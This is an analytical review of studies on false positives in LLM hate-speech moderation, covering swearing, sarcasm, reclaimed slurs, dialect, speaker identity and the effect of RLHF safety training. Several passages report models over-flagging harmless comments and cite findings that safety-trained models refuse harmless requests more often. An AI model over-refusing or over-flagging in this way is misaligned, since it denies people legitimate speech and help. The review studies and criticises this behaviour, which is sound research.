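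The three models had 12 false positives in common. If their errors were unrelated, about 0.3 would be expected, so some comments seem to mislead models in general. But those 12 are only a seventh of Claude's false positives and a smaller share of the other models', so most errors were specific to one or two models.

Two annotators then looked for causes in 200 disagreements, including 50 false positives and 50 misses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini often flagged comments about a creator's mental health, even kind ones. Gemini, for example, flagged "please take care of yourself". Claude's false positives were more often sarcasm, roasts and exaggeration, and Muminovic suggests that Claude gave more weight to politeness. The contrasts between models are impressions, because the paper gives no counts for these themes and 50 false positives is an average of only about 17 for each of the three models.

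Muminovic's section on humour and satire describes comments that models flagged as hostile but annotators did not. GPT-4.1 flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", which Muminovic considers ordinary exaggerated criticism in entertainment. Gemini flagged "2:33 too much jiggling". All three models flagged a comment that a video sounded like a remembrance video for Cobain (presumably the singer Kurt Cobain, though the anonymised comment gives only the surname). The annotators took it as a remark about style.

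Few of these comments are jokes in the usual sense. The person who wrote "Can't sing for nothing!!!!" probably meant it, and the singer might find it hurtful. The comment seems acceptable mainly because it judges a performance, as people do under music videos.

The models also missed some real abuse that was phrased as a joke. GPT-4.1 missed "every time I see you in the hospital I smile", and Claude missed "Send this man back to Arkham", a reference to the asylum in the Batman stories. Claude had the highest share of sarcastic or exaggerated comments among its false positives, and it also missed the largest number of harmful comments.

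### Swearing and exaggeration

Swearing is the best-documented misleading cue. Gerritsen (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on OLID's 860 test tweets for a master's thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, *Exploring Implicit Abusive Speech Detection*. Other researchers had already relabelled these tweets as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive. The prompt contained no examples but told the model to reason step by step, including about the target.

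OLID's annotators had labeled 62 tweets offensive that later annotators judged not abusive. Qwen2.5 flagged 30 of these (48%), compared with 79 of the other 620 harmless tweets (13%). The gap is large, but the 62 tweets are borderline because the two groups of annotators disagreed about them, and some of the flags are defensible.

Gerritsen found that the false alarms among the 62 often contained swear words or slurs in a friendly or conversational tone. One was the tweet "What the f\*\*\* did he do this time?" A human reader can tell that the swear word expresses exasperation. The tweet also criticises what the man did without insulting who he is, and Gerritsen thinks models need to learn this distinction.

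Exaggeration also leads to wrong flags. Claude and Gemini flagged a YouTube comment that somebody "ain't even real". Taken literally, this denies that the person exists, but Muminovic's annotators recognized it as a stock phrase from memes. All three models flagged "Y'all are so toxic", although it singles nobody out and is itself a complaint about hostility.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, lists swearing and slurs in exaggerated remarks as one category of content that the services wrongly flag. It lists jokes and sarcasm among the forms of hate that the services miss.

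### People whom a comment only discusses

The remark about the singer is one of many false positives in which a model treats the subject of a comment as a victim. Kumar and colleagues report this mistake in 47% of GPT-4's false positives. That figure isn't in their table of causes, but it equals the shares for language and tone combined, so it may describe the same comments in a different way.

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a sports fan who wrote, "Not the players bro.. Buh foolish coach". GPT-4 flagged the comment because the coach might find it hurtful. They object that the coach wasn't part of the conversation, but that alone doesn't make the flag wrong, because the targets of incitement are often absent too. A human reader also knows that the speaker is addressing another fan, that fans routinely blame coaches for results, and that "foolish" is mild by the standards of sport.

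Gerritsen used OLID's labels to test whether Qwen2.5 does worse on tweets that have no target, as it might if models often mistake the target. The mix of targeted and untargeted tweets was roughly the same among the model's right and wrong answers, and Gerritsen concludes in the thesis that targeting doesn't explain the errors.

The comparison covers only tweets that count as abusive under the new labels, so it includes abuse that Qwen2.5 missed or miscategorized but not the harmless tweets it flagged. OLID's test set also has only 27 untargeted offensive tweets, too few to detect a modest difference. Even with more tweets, a label recording whether a tweet has a target wouldn't show whether the model wrongly identified one.

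*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) offers better evidence about false alarms. It compares harmless comments that contain the word "you" with harmless ones that don't, across several collections. When Haiku, a small Claude model, answered the same question as each collection's human raters, it flagged the comments with "you" between 2.9 and 7.8 percentage points more often. For a second model, the gap was 1.9 to 5.7 points. These gaps matter because false alarms were fairly rare. The question about hate speech produced flags on 5.8% of the harmless comments from Reddit and 12.6% from the social network Gab.

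Owen's comment about the toast contains this cue twice. But comments with "you" may also differ in other ways, such as being replies, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the word causes the flag.

### In-group terms and dialect

Forster, Quintino Gouveia and colleagues (2026), in *hatespeech AI biases 2026*, describe errors that involve knowledge of a community. The five authors, postgraduate students at Sciences Po in Paris, drew 500 posts at random from HateXplain, a collection of Twitter and Gab posts. Two of the students labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech without seeing the original labels. The team asked Claude and xAI's Grok to choose from the same three labels and name the group targeted. The prompt, given on their methods page, *Annotation*, defined none of these terms.

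In *Qualitative analysis*, the students discuss a tweet about "taking down these knotless braids". The writer swears, calls something "ghetto", says "i quit" and adds a laughing emoji. The annotators labelled the tweet normal, while the models labelled it offensive. The annotators took the hairstyle as a sign that the writer was Black and was joking about their own hair. They think the models reacted to "ghetto" and the swear word. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but "offensive" is a defensible label for a tweet with strong swearing. Calling it hate speech would have been a clear mistake.

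In *Quantitative Analysis*, Grok labelled 237 of the 500 posts as hate speech and Claude 173, while the two annotators agreed on that label for only 20. But the annotators called most of the disputed posts offensive. Where they agreed, they labelled as "normal" only about 7% of the posts Claude had called hate speech and about one in six of those Grok had.

The students also had an unusually narrow idea of hate speech. Among posts where a majority of the original crowd workers agreed on a label, the workers labelled 28% as hate speech and the students about 6%. Both student annotators labelled one post containing an antisemitic slur as normal, and according to the write-up, they may have missed the slur. The project's examples are therefore more useful than its error rates.

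Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested reclaimed slurs more systematically. They gave eight language models, four general-purpose and four built for moderation, 300 posts that contained the n-word, the b-word or a homophobic slur. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. With a basic prompt, none of the models beat the 59% accuracy that a program would get by always answering "reclaimed". WildGuard, a moderation model that the Allen Institute for AI built mainly to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post.

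Agreement with the community was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where almost every system scored around or below chance. People of all kinds use the b-word in a friendly way, so the models' training data probably contains many examples of this use. This fits the suggestion that listeners learn the friendly sense of some insults as a second meaning.

Another difference is knowledge of the speaker. The annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group, which a post on its own seldom makes clear. An earlier study, *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), found that none of five models exceeded 40% precision on posts by in-group writers.

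"False positive" is a shaky term for such posts because the annotators often disagreed about how to label them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement among the annotators of its 300 posts was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that disagrees with the majority label may therefore still agree with many community members.

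### Playful insults

Real examples of playful insults are harder to find because most of these collections consist of isolated comments, often about strangers. One tweet in the Sciences Po sample comes close. The writer reports that a colleague "said i look like a subway surfer", apparently a reference to the mobile game, and uses a form of the n-word for the colleague. Both models labelled the tweet offensive, while the annotators saw humour and in-group slang. The writer is repeating a joke at their own expense, which suggests they took it well.

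*Sarc7* (2025) has a cleaner example, though the models had to identify types of sarcasm, not hate speech. In a scene from a sitcom, Raj asks his friend Howard whether two others took a walk down "Liars' Lane". When Howard doesn't understand, Raj explains: "A lane frequented by liars. Like you, you big liar!" The human label was "not sarcastic", but every model tested chose "obnoxious sarcasm". When the prompt asked about emotions, the answer also included disgust.

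The models had the preceding lines of dialogue, so missing context can't fully explain the error. They seem to have relied on the accusation and the exaggeration and given too little weight to how silly the exchange is. A human reader can recognize the silliness from the childish insult "you big liar", just as they can from "muppet" in Owen's comment.

### Sarcasm taken literally

Some real comments have misled models in the way that the invented one about women and maps might. In the r/worldnews study, a commenter asked another user whether they knew that businessmen existed besides "your Jew Boogeyman". GPT-3.5 flagged this as hate speech, although the commenter was defending Jewish people against a conspiracy theory. A human reader can tell from the word "your" alone that the commenter is attributing the theory to the other user.

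Grok made a similar mistake when it labelled a post as hate speech against Jews for mocking "nazi wannabes" who complain about Israel but don't want Jews in their own country either. It gave the same label to a post that accused somebody of collaborating with neo-Nazis on a documentary, which isn't sarcastic. Words associated with antisemitism seem to have been enough to trigger the label, regardless of how the writer used them.

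Models can fail even when the speaker clearly marks an opinion as someone else's. HateCheck is a set of short sentences, each written to test one ability of a hate speech detector. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), models did worst on the HateCheck sentences that oppose hate, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" Sarcasm should be even harder, because it has no quotation marks or "if you say" to separate the speaker's opinion from someone else's.

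Better definitions of hate speech may not help much, at least with small models. Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, tried seven definitions on Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B. Some errors persisted under every definition, and sentences that depended on context remained difficult.

### Comparing flagged jokes with the jokes that pass

Studies that start from errors can't measure how much a cue raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose 40 of 100 false positives are jokes. If jokes also make up 40% of all the harmless comments, joking makes no difference. If they make up only 4%, a harmless joke is 16 times as likely to draw a flag as any other harmless comment. In general, if *s* is the share of false positives that are jokes and *b* is the share of all harmless comments that are jokes, then

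*f*<sub>j</sub> / *f*<sub>p</sub> = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *b*) / *b*].

Error coding provides an estimate of *s* but not of *b*, because nobody codes the harmless jokes that the model passed.

The coder also has to guess what caused the wrong label. The tweet about braids combines swearing, the word "ghetto", informal spelling and a joke, and any of these could have triggered it. Asking the model to explain its label doesn't show which one did. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations repeated the wording of those definitions whichever label they gave.

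The Turkish dataset from Metin and Keküllüoğlu includes the harmless comments that the models correctly left unflagged, and readers can calculate the numbers of false positives from the reported precision and recall.

| Model | Harmless sarcastic entries flagged (of 107) | Harmless plain entries flagged (of 124) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59 (55%) | 32 (26%) | 29 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64 (60%) | 52 (42%) | 18 points |

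The margins of error are about 12 and 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain why both models flagged harmless sarcasm more often than harmless plain speech. Unlike on the YouTube comments, the two models made mostly the same errors, and both wrongly flagged 46 of the sarcastic entries. The researchers read the false positives and found that many were political comment and criticism. If the sarcastic entries were more political than the plain ones, some of the difference may be due to politics rather than sarcasm.

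## Experiments that change the words, the topic or the speaker

Researchers can change one feature of a comment, keep the rest and see whether the label changes. This separates the effects of features that occur together, such as sarcasm and politics, which counting a model's errors can't do. If a model doesn't flag "The train is late again" but flags the same sentence with a swear word added, the swear word caused the flag, at least for that model and sentence.

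Only some of these experiments test whether models label a comment as hate speech. In others, models judge whether a comment is toxic or whether a speaker means harm. A cue that changes those judgments may have a weaker effect, or none, on a hate speech label.

### Adding and removing swear words

The most direct test of swearing is *Profanity as a cue*, a paper by Ye, Song and colleagues for the March 2026 meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. They sorted HateCheck's English test sentences by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity, then gave the sentences to four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen 3) and to Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model.

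They edited the sentences in three ways:

- They replaced a swear word with a blank placeholder.
- They replaced it with a tag that read "profanity", so that the model could tell there had been a swear word but not which one.
- They added a general swear word to the end of a sentence that had none.

When the placeholder hid the swear word in a harmless sentence, accuracy rose sharply, often to nearly 100%. Adding a swear word to harmless sentences greatly reduced accuracy, especially for the bigger models. Llama Guard 3 was the most robust to both edits. Adding a swear word to a hateful sentence had little effect.

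Ye and colleagues chart these changes but don't state what share of the labels flipped. They also write that profanity shifts the models' attention away from hateful meaning, but they report no measurements of attention. Their evidence is the changed labels, which would look the same if the models had detected the hateful meaning but given it too little weight.

The edits to harmless sentences are more informative than the edits to hateful ones. A complaint about a late train is harmless with or without the swear word, so a changed label is a mistake. The hateful sentences with profanity seem to include slurs, and hiding a slur can remove the hate. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some of these sentences may no longer be hateful after the edit. Some of the harmless sentences are borderline too, because HateCheck counts insults to individuals as harmless, and a swear word makes an insult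 more aggressive.

Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the errors from added swear words in the larger models but often increased them in the smaller ones. The wording of the request may be partly responsible for the increase, because it had the models check for profanity or offensive language before deciding whether the text was hateful. That could easily make a swear word seem more important.

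The same researchers also tested sentences in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans from a dataset called REACT. They didn't edit these, so the comparison is between different sentences. The error rates below are calculated from the average accuracies they report for prompts without examples.

| Model | Harmless sentences without profanity flagged | Harmless sentences with profanity flagged |
|---|---|---|
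| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3% | 23% |

Llama Guard 3's advantage in English disappears here. People also found harmless swearing harder to judge. Pairs of annotators agreed on 86% of the harmless sentences with profanity and 96% of those without it.

### False alarms without offensive words

Many wrongly flagged comments contain no offensive words, so swearing can't explain every false alarm. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected comments that annotators had found harmless in three English datasets. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the comments by whether they contained an insult, a slur or profanity, and asked GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic.

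| Dataset | With offensive terms: flagged | Without offensive terms: flagged | Share of false positives without offensive terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 3,122 of 4,264 (73%) | 1,080 of 13,605 (8%) | 26% |
| SBIC | 2,315 of 6,462 (36%) | 1,686 of 23,457 (7%) | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 674 of 1,381 (49%) | 1,589 of 28,619 (6%) | 70% |

They ran the test on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, with ten other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and small versions of Llama and Gemma. All eleven models flagged harmless comments more often when they contained offensive terms. Newer models have since replaced all eleven.

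Wang and colleagues conclude that roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives had no offensive term. Across the three datasets the share is 42%, but it depends heavily on how the model is prompted. When GPT-4o instead rated toxicity from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counted as a flag, the share was 24%. That is still over 1,200 false positives that swearing and insults can't explain.

The 73% for IsHate probably overstates GPT-4o's mistakes, because IsHate's annotators looked for hate speech, whereas GPT-4o looked for toxicity, which is broader.

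### Imagined speakers and situations

To find out what else might lead to a flag, Wang and colleagues first asked models to explain their false positives. The explanations were vague. For example, GPT's explanation for flagging "Can you read?" was that the writer probably wanted to belittle somebody's intelligence. So they tried a less direct method with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B.

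Researchers took harmless comments that a model had wrongly flagged, all under ten words long and free of offensive terms. They asked the same model who was most likely to have made each comment, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo's answer was somebody in a heated argument on an online forum.

The next step was to measure whether a topic, such as politics, was more prominent in the imagined scenario than in the comment. A separate program turned the topic's keywords, the comment and the scenario into lists of numbers that represent meaning. The similarity between two lists then shows roughly how related two texts are. For a topic *t*, a comment *c* and its scenario *s*, the gap is

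*g* = similarity(*t*, *s*) − similarity(*t*, *c*).

A positive gap means that the scenario is closer to politics than the comment was. The topic amplification index is the share of comments with a positive gap minus the share with a negative one:

*I* = P(*g* > 0) − P(*g* < 0).

If the gap for politics is positive for 80 of 100 comments and negative for the other 20, the index is 0.6. (Wang and colleagues calculate the two shares from a smoothed curve, which makes little difference.)

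A high index may only mean that the model mentions politics in most of its scenarios. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure for harmless comments that the model had correctly passed, and subtracted the new index from the first. If the index for passed comments is 0.2, the difference is 0.4, and politics is more typical of the scenarios for wrongly flagged comments.

For all three models, the difference was strongly positive for debate, conspiracy and politics but close to zero for most racial groups. GPT-4 Turbo produced the fewest false positives but had the largest differences for those three topics.

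The method itself accounts for some of this. Wang and colleagues took their main list of topics from the scenarios for wrongly flagged comments, and they acknowledge that this made those topics likely to score higher in those scenarios. The index also records only the direction of each gap, so a scenario that is barely more political than the comment counts as much as one about an election.

A scenario also isn't evidence of how the model reached its label, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a different question. Wang and colleagues are careful not to treat it as an explanation. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo flagged "doubtful any brain damage will be noticeable" as toxic but imagined the speaker as a television viewer joking about a silly character's minor accident. If that scenario had determined the label, the model probably wouldn't have flagged the comment.

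### Changing the topic

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of topic more directly by putting an introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments. The neutral version was "In a discussion about something, someone commented:". Other versions named a topic and a type of speaker. Each model rated every comment with each introduction. The table shows the share of comments the models flagged.

| Introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
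|---|---|---|---|
| Something, someone | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The politician version raised the false positive rate by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. In 5,000 comments, that is 13 more false positives from GPT-4, 45 from GPT-3.5 and 30 from Llama 3.1. GPT-3.5's rate nearly doubled, but only because it started so low. The effect is probably real, as it is at least twice the standard error for each model, but it is far too small to explain most false positives.

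The effect may not come from the topic, because the introduction also changes the speaker, from "someone" to "a politician". The other political versions suggest that the speaker matters more. GPT-4 flagged the same number of comments from a Democrat discussing politics as from someone discussing something, so the word "politics" alone doesn't seem to have made a difference. All three models flagged more comments when the Democrat was replaced with a Republican, even though the topic stayed the same.

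### Changing the group

Zhang and colleagues blamed many false alarms on harmless statements about sensitive groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested whether the group a statement mentions affects how models label it. They used 421 HateCheck sentences, each in seven versions that differ only in the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. In September 2026 they asked four current Chinese models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) to label each version.

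For harmless sentences, the group made little difference. GLM flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This gap probably overstates any bias, because 8 of the 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Among the sentences that HateCheck has for all seven groups, GLM flagged those about Black people 3.6 percentage points more often than the others, with a margin of error almost as large as that difference.

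This result doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because Wang and Song always replaced one protected group with another. To test whether mentioning any protected group makes a false alarm more likely, they would also have needed versions about a group that isn't protected, such as plumbers.

The group mattered more for hateful sentences. Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups, and DeepSeek missed it 4.4 points more often. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand trans people like you" hateful but passed the same sentence about women as "personal dislike". The phrase "like you" can therefore lead a model to overlook a group, although it might lead a model to see one in Owen's comment about the toast.

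All four models made the same mistake on 26 sentences. If their errors were unrelated, this would have happened on about three. In 24 of the sentences, such as "You are human garbage", the models labelled abuse of an individual or an unprotected group as hate speech. This is good evidence that current models still confuse personal abuse with hate speech, but these sentences are sincere insults, with no sign of joking.

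### Changing who tells the joke

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, an April 2026 study, kept the joke the same and changed who told it to whom. The researchers put each joke into the sentence "[speaker] says to [listener]" and asked a model whether the speaker's intent was benign, malicious or uncertain. They then swapped the two people. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a fast version of Grok 4.

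One experiment began with 400 jokes that didn't mention anyone's identity. When an able-bodied person told them to a disabled person, the models judged 46% of them malicious, compared with 21% when the roles were reversed. The figure was 52% when a wealthy person told the jokes to a poor person and 31% in the reverse case. It was 39% when a White person told them to a Black person and 26% in the reverse case.

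The differences were usually larger for jokes that belittled a group that neither person belonged to. The models judged 73% of jokes about Chinese people malicious when a White speaker told them to a Black listener, and 44% when a Black speaker told them to a White listener.

In another part of the study, the models played the listener and wrote a reply to the joke. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how well the listener took the joke. Human annotators also scored 400 of the replies, which covered ten jokes. Here each character had ten privileged or ten marginalised traits at once.

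| Who scored the replies | Privileged speaker, marginalised listener | Marginalised speaker, privileged listener | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.36 | 3.14 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 2.57 | 3.73 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.81 | 3.52 | 0.70 |

The human scores don't quite support the study's conclusion that people and models alike judge humour about marginalised groups more strictly, because the annotators scored the replies and not the jokes. The scores do confirm that the models wrote less welcoming replies for marginalised listeners, and that GPT-4o rated the difference between the replies as larger than people did.

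Treating the two directions differently can be reasonable. The speaker's identity helps show what a remark means, as with reclaimed slurs, and also affects how much harm it does. A rich man's joke about poverty can humiliate a poor listener in a way that a poor man's joke about wealth seldom humiliates a rich one. The researchers say that a fair model shouldn't treat every pairing identically. The models' answers also have a Gricean explanation. A prompt that describes two people only as "wealthy" and "poor" implies that wealth matters to the joke, and a human reader might infer the same.

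That defence is weaker for jokes that have nothing to do with identity. Only a quarter of the 400 jokes came from the category the researchers call aggressive, so a model that labels half of all the jokes malicious is probably wrong about many, regardless of any assumptions about the rich. The models could also answer "uncertain", which would often have been sensible, but they rarely did.

In a test with characters who differed in a single trait, the models' replies scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher when the prompt described the two people as friends at a casual dinner than when it specified no relationship. The models apparently predict that friends will take jokes better, so they may be able to use information about a friendship when the prompt includes it, but a moderation prompt that contains only Owen's comment does not.

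### Changing the dialect

Dialect is another clue to who is speaking. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers that predate large language models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels were part of the cause, because annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect.

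Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ran a controlled test on 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 20 short messages that expressed frustration or confronted somebody, each with the same content in Standard American English and African American English. The African American English versions used features such as "ain't", double negatives and dropped forms of "to be".

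On average, the models labeled the African American English versions toxic 9 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 models showed a gap in that direction. All 19 also rated these versions angrier, by an average of 15 points. Because the content is the same, the gap is evidence of bias even without human labels for comparison.

The 20 pairs are a small sample, however, and Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features. Real speakers don't use every feature wherever grammar allows it, so some messages may read like caricatures, and the models may have reacted partly to that. The question was also about toxicity, not hate speech.

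In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in short, bland self-introductions. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with typically Black names as more aggressive, but by only about one percentage point on average. Dialect may be a stronger cue than the name, although the introductions gave the models far less to interpret as aggression than the angry messages did.

### Changing the writer of a slur

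To study reclaimed slurs, Chance and colleagues asked human annotators whether they would report the same post if its writer belonged to the group the slur targets and if the writer did not. They compared the answers with scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity scoring service that predates the current models. Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for outsiders on the n-word and the homophobic slur, but closer to the answers for group members on the b-word.

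Chance and Chang used the same posts to test language models, but they changed the instructions and did not specify the writer. When they added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 identified reclaimed posts better, while Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. Most of the labels that Gemma 2 changed were corrections, but most of those that Llama 3 and WildChat changed were new mistakes.

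ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved the most after the researchers added a line to its policy exempting reclaimed language. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to greater leniency overall rather than better recognition of reclaimed use. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the model may have recognised some of them, but the added line also makes it more likely to miss real abuse.

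These experiments show that instructions can change how a model labels a slur, but not how much the label depends on who the writer appears to be. Measuring that would require giving the model the two versions that the human annotators judged.

### Which cues have causal support

Swearing is the best-supported cause of false alarms about hate speech, because adding or hiding a swear word changes the label of sentences that are harmless with or without it. There is also causal evidence for dialect, but it concerns toxicity rather than hate speech. Changing the speaker's identity changes how malicious a model rates a joke, and some of that change may be justified. The evidence for political topics is weak, since the only direct test found a small effect that may be due to the speaker rather than the topic.

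Sarcasm, exaggeration and the word "you" could explain many of the errors, but none of these experiments changed any of them on its own. The effect of "you" would be easy to test by changing "you absolute muppet" to "that absolute muppet" in many comments.

Sarcasm is harder to test because researchers can't add or remove it by changing a single word. They could instead write a plain version that makes the same point, replacing "Incredible, given that women can't read maps" with "She has shown how silly it is to say that women can't read maps." Both versions mention the stereotype and reject it, so a model that flags only the sarcastic one has probably failed to recognise the rejection. Researchers can't reword banter this way, because removing the insult would remove the banter too. They have to keep Owen's words and change the information they give the model about him and Ruth.

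## Comparisons of models with different training

A common explanation for false alarms is that safety training makes a model flag anything suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives this explanation for a harmless meme that two models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, labelled hateful. LLaVA's explanation cited a derogatory statement about somebody's religion that the meme didn't contain. The paper concludes that safety training about the word "Jewish" overrode the neutral context. But this conclusion rests on the models' explanations of their own labels, and a model with no safety training might also associate the word with hate. To test whether safety training is responsible, researchers have to compare models with different amounts of it.

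*Optimus* (2025) describes three kinds of safety training that Meta used on LLaMA 2-Chat, a chat model from 2023. Meta trained the model on hostile requests paired with safe answers. It also used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kinds of answers people prefer, and had a separate model score answers for safety. Finally, Meta had the model write answers under an instruction to be safe, then trained it to give those answers without the instruction. None of these steps teaches a model to label other people's comments, so any change in how it labels them would be a side effect.

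There is some reason to expect safety training to make models mislabel more harmless comments. *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection* (Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, 2025) cites Meta's finding that LLaMA 2-Chat refused more harmless requests when its training included more safety data. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models and found that they often refuse to rewrite hate speech in harmless language. Refusing a task is different from mislabelling a comment, though, since a model could refuse to rewrite a text and still label it correctly.

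### Counting predicted and actual labels

Zhang, Hangya and Fraser tested four models zero-shot on English datasets. Google's Flan-T5 XL and Meta's OPT-IML had instruction tuning, training on many tasks phrased as instructions, including some abuse detection tasks. LLaMA 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 had instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

For each label, the researchers calculated what they call prediction bias:

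bias = (texts the model gave the label − texts that people gave it) / texts that people gave it.

Suppose five of ten texts are abusive, and a model flags six, four of them correctly. Its bias is (6 − 5)/5, or +20%. A model that flags nothing has a bias of −100%. Both models have an F1 score of 67% on the harmless texts, so the researchers wanted another measure. But a model that flagged all five harmless texts and none of the abusive ones would have a bias of zero, because the measure only compares the number of flagged texts with the number of abusive texts.

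The table gives the bias for the abusive label. HASOC contains posts from Twitter and Facebook, and HatEval contains tweets labelled for hate against immigrants and women. The paper describes its 5,000 "Civil Comments" as coming from Wikipedia, so they may not be the news-site comments that Wang and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Share abusive | LLaMA 2-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Flan-T5 | OPT-IML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
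| Civil Comments | 8% | +508% | +86% | −32% | +112% |
| HASOC | 25% | +2% | +7% | −24% | −60% |
| OLID | 28% | +29% | +5% | −38% | −47% |
| HatEval | 43% | +15% | −16% | 0% | −52% |

Zhang, Hangya and Fraser conclude that RLHF leads models to label any suspicious sentence as abusive. They think the other two models flag too little because the abuse datasets used in instruction tuning contain mostly harmless text.

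Most of the table fits this, with two clear exceptions. GPT-3.5 flagged too few tweets on HatEval, and OPT-IML, which had no RLHF, flagged more than twice as many comments as it should have on Civil Comments. GPT-3.5's tendency to over-flag also depends heavily on Civil Comments. Its average bias is +21% across all four datasets, but about −1% without that one. Zhang and colleagues' earlier study of implicit hate, which tested whether "exaggerated safety" carries over to labelling, also found GPT-3.5 slightly more likely to miss hate than to over-flag.

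### How rare abuse inflates the figures

Prediction bias depends on how common abuse is, so the 508% figure does not necessarily mean that LLaMA 2-Chat behaved very differently on Civil Comments. The model in the forum example flags 670 comments in a set containing 200 hateful ones, a bias of +235%. If 30% of the comments were hateful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a bias of about +2%.

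False positive rates don't have this problem, and it is possible to work them out from the reported bias and F1 scores.

| Dataset | LLaMA 2-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Flan-T5 | OPT-IML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 45% | 11% | 3% | 15% |
| HASOC | 14% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| OLID | 22% | 15% | 4% | 8% |
| HatEval | 35% | 21% | 26% | 11% |

LLaMA 2-Chat flags harmless text as hate speech too often. On Civil Comments, it flagged nearly 2,100 of the 4,600 harmless comments, and no other model had a clearly higher rate on any dataset. The evidence that GPT-3.5 over-flags is weaker, because it flagged a smaller share of harmless texts than OPT-IML did on Civil Comments and a smaller share than Flan-T5 did on HatEval.

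OPT-IML's rates of flagging harmless text were mostly low, but it also caught only 21% to 37% of the abusive texts, depending on the dataset, whereas LLaMA 2-Chat caught 61% to 86%. OPT-IML's low rates therefore don't mean it was good at recognising harmless text. Some of the difference between the models is because LLaMA 2-Chat flagged more of both abusive and harmless text.

Two other datasets, HateXplain and a 2017 collection by Thomas Davidson and colleagues, separate hate speech from offensive language. On average across the two, OPT-IML used the hate speech label 115% too often, Flan-T5 62%, LLaMA 2-Chat 56% and GPT-3.5 16%. The explanation fits these results less well, because the models without RLHF, OPT-IML and Flan-T5, overused the label more. However, an average of two datasets is a rough guide, and only 6% of Davidson's tweets are hate speech.

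The models with RLHF labelled far more of the normal posts in HateXplain as offensive or hateful. LLaMA 2-Chat did so for about 78% of them and GPT-3.5 for about 73%, compared with about 46% for Flan-T5 and 35% for OPT-IML. GPT-3.5 mostly chose "offensive". It used that label more than two and a half times as often as it should have, and used "hate speech" less than half as often as it should have. If RLHF caused this, it made GPT-3.5 overuse "offensive" but not "hate speech". A prompt that offers only "hateful" and "not hateful" could hide this difference.

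It isn't clear that RLHF caused the difference. The four models are old, and they also differ in size, developer and training data. OPT-IML has 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, while LLaMA 2-Chat has 7 billion. Size may have its own effect, though perhaps in the opposite direction, with smaller models flagging more harmless comments. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the small Llama 3.1 8B flagged several times as many as GPT-4 did.

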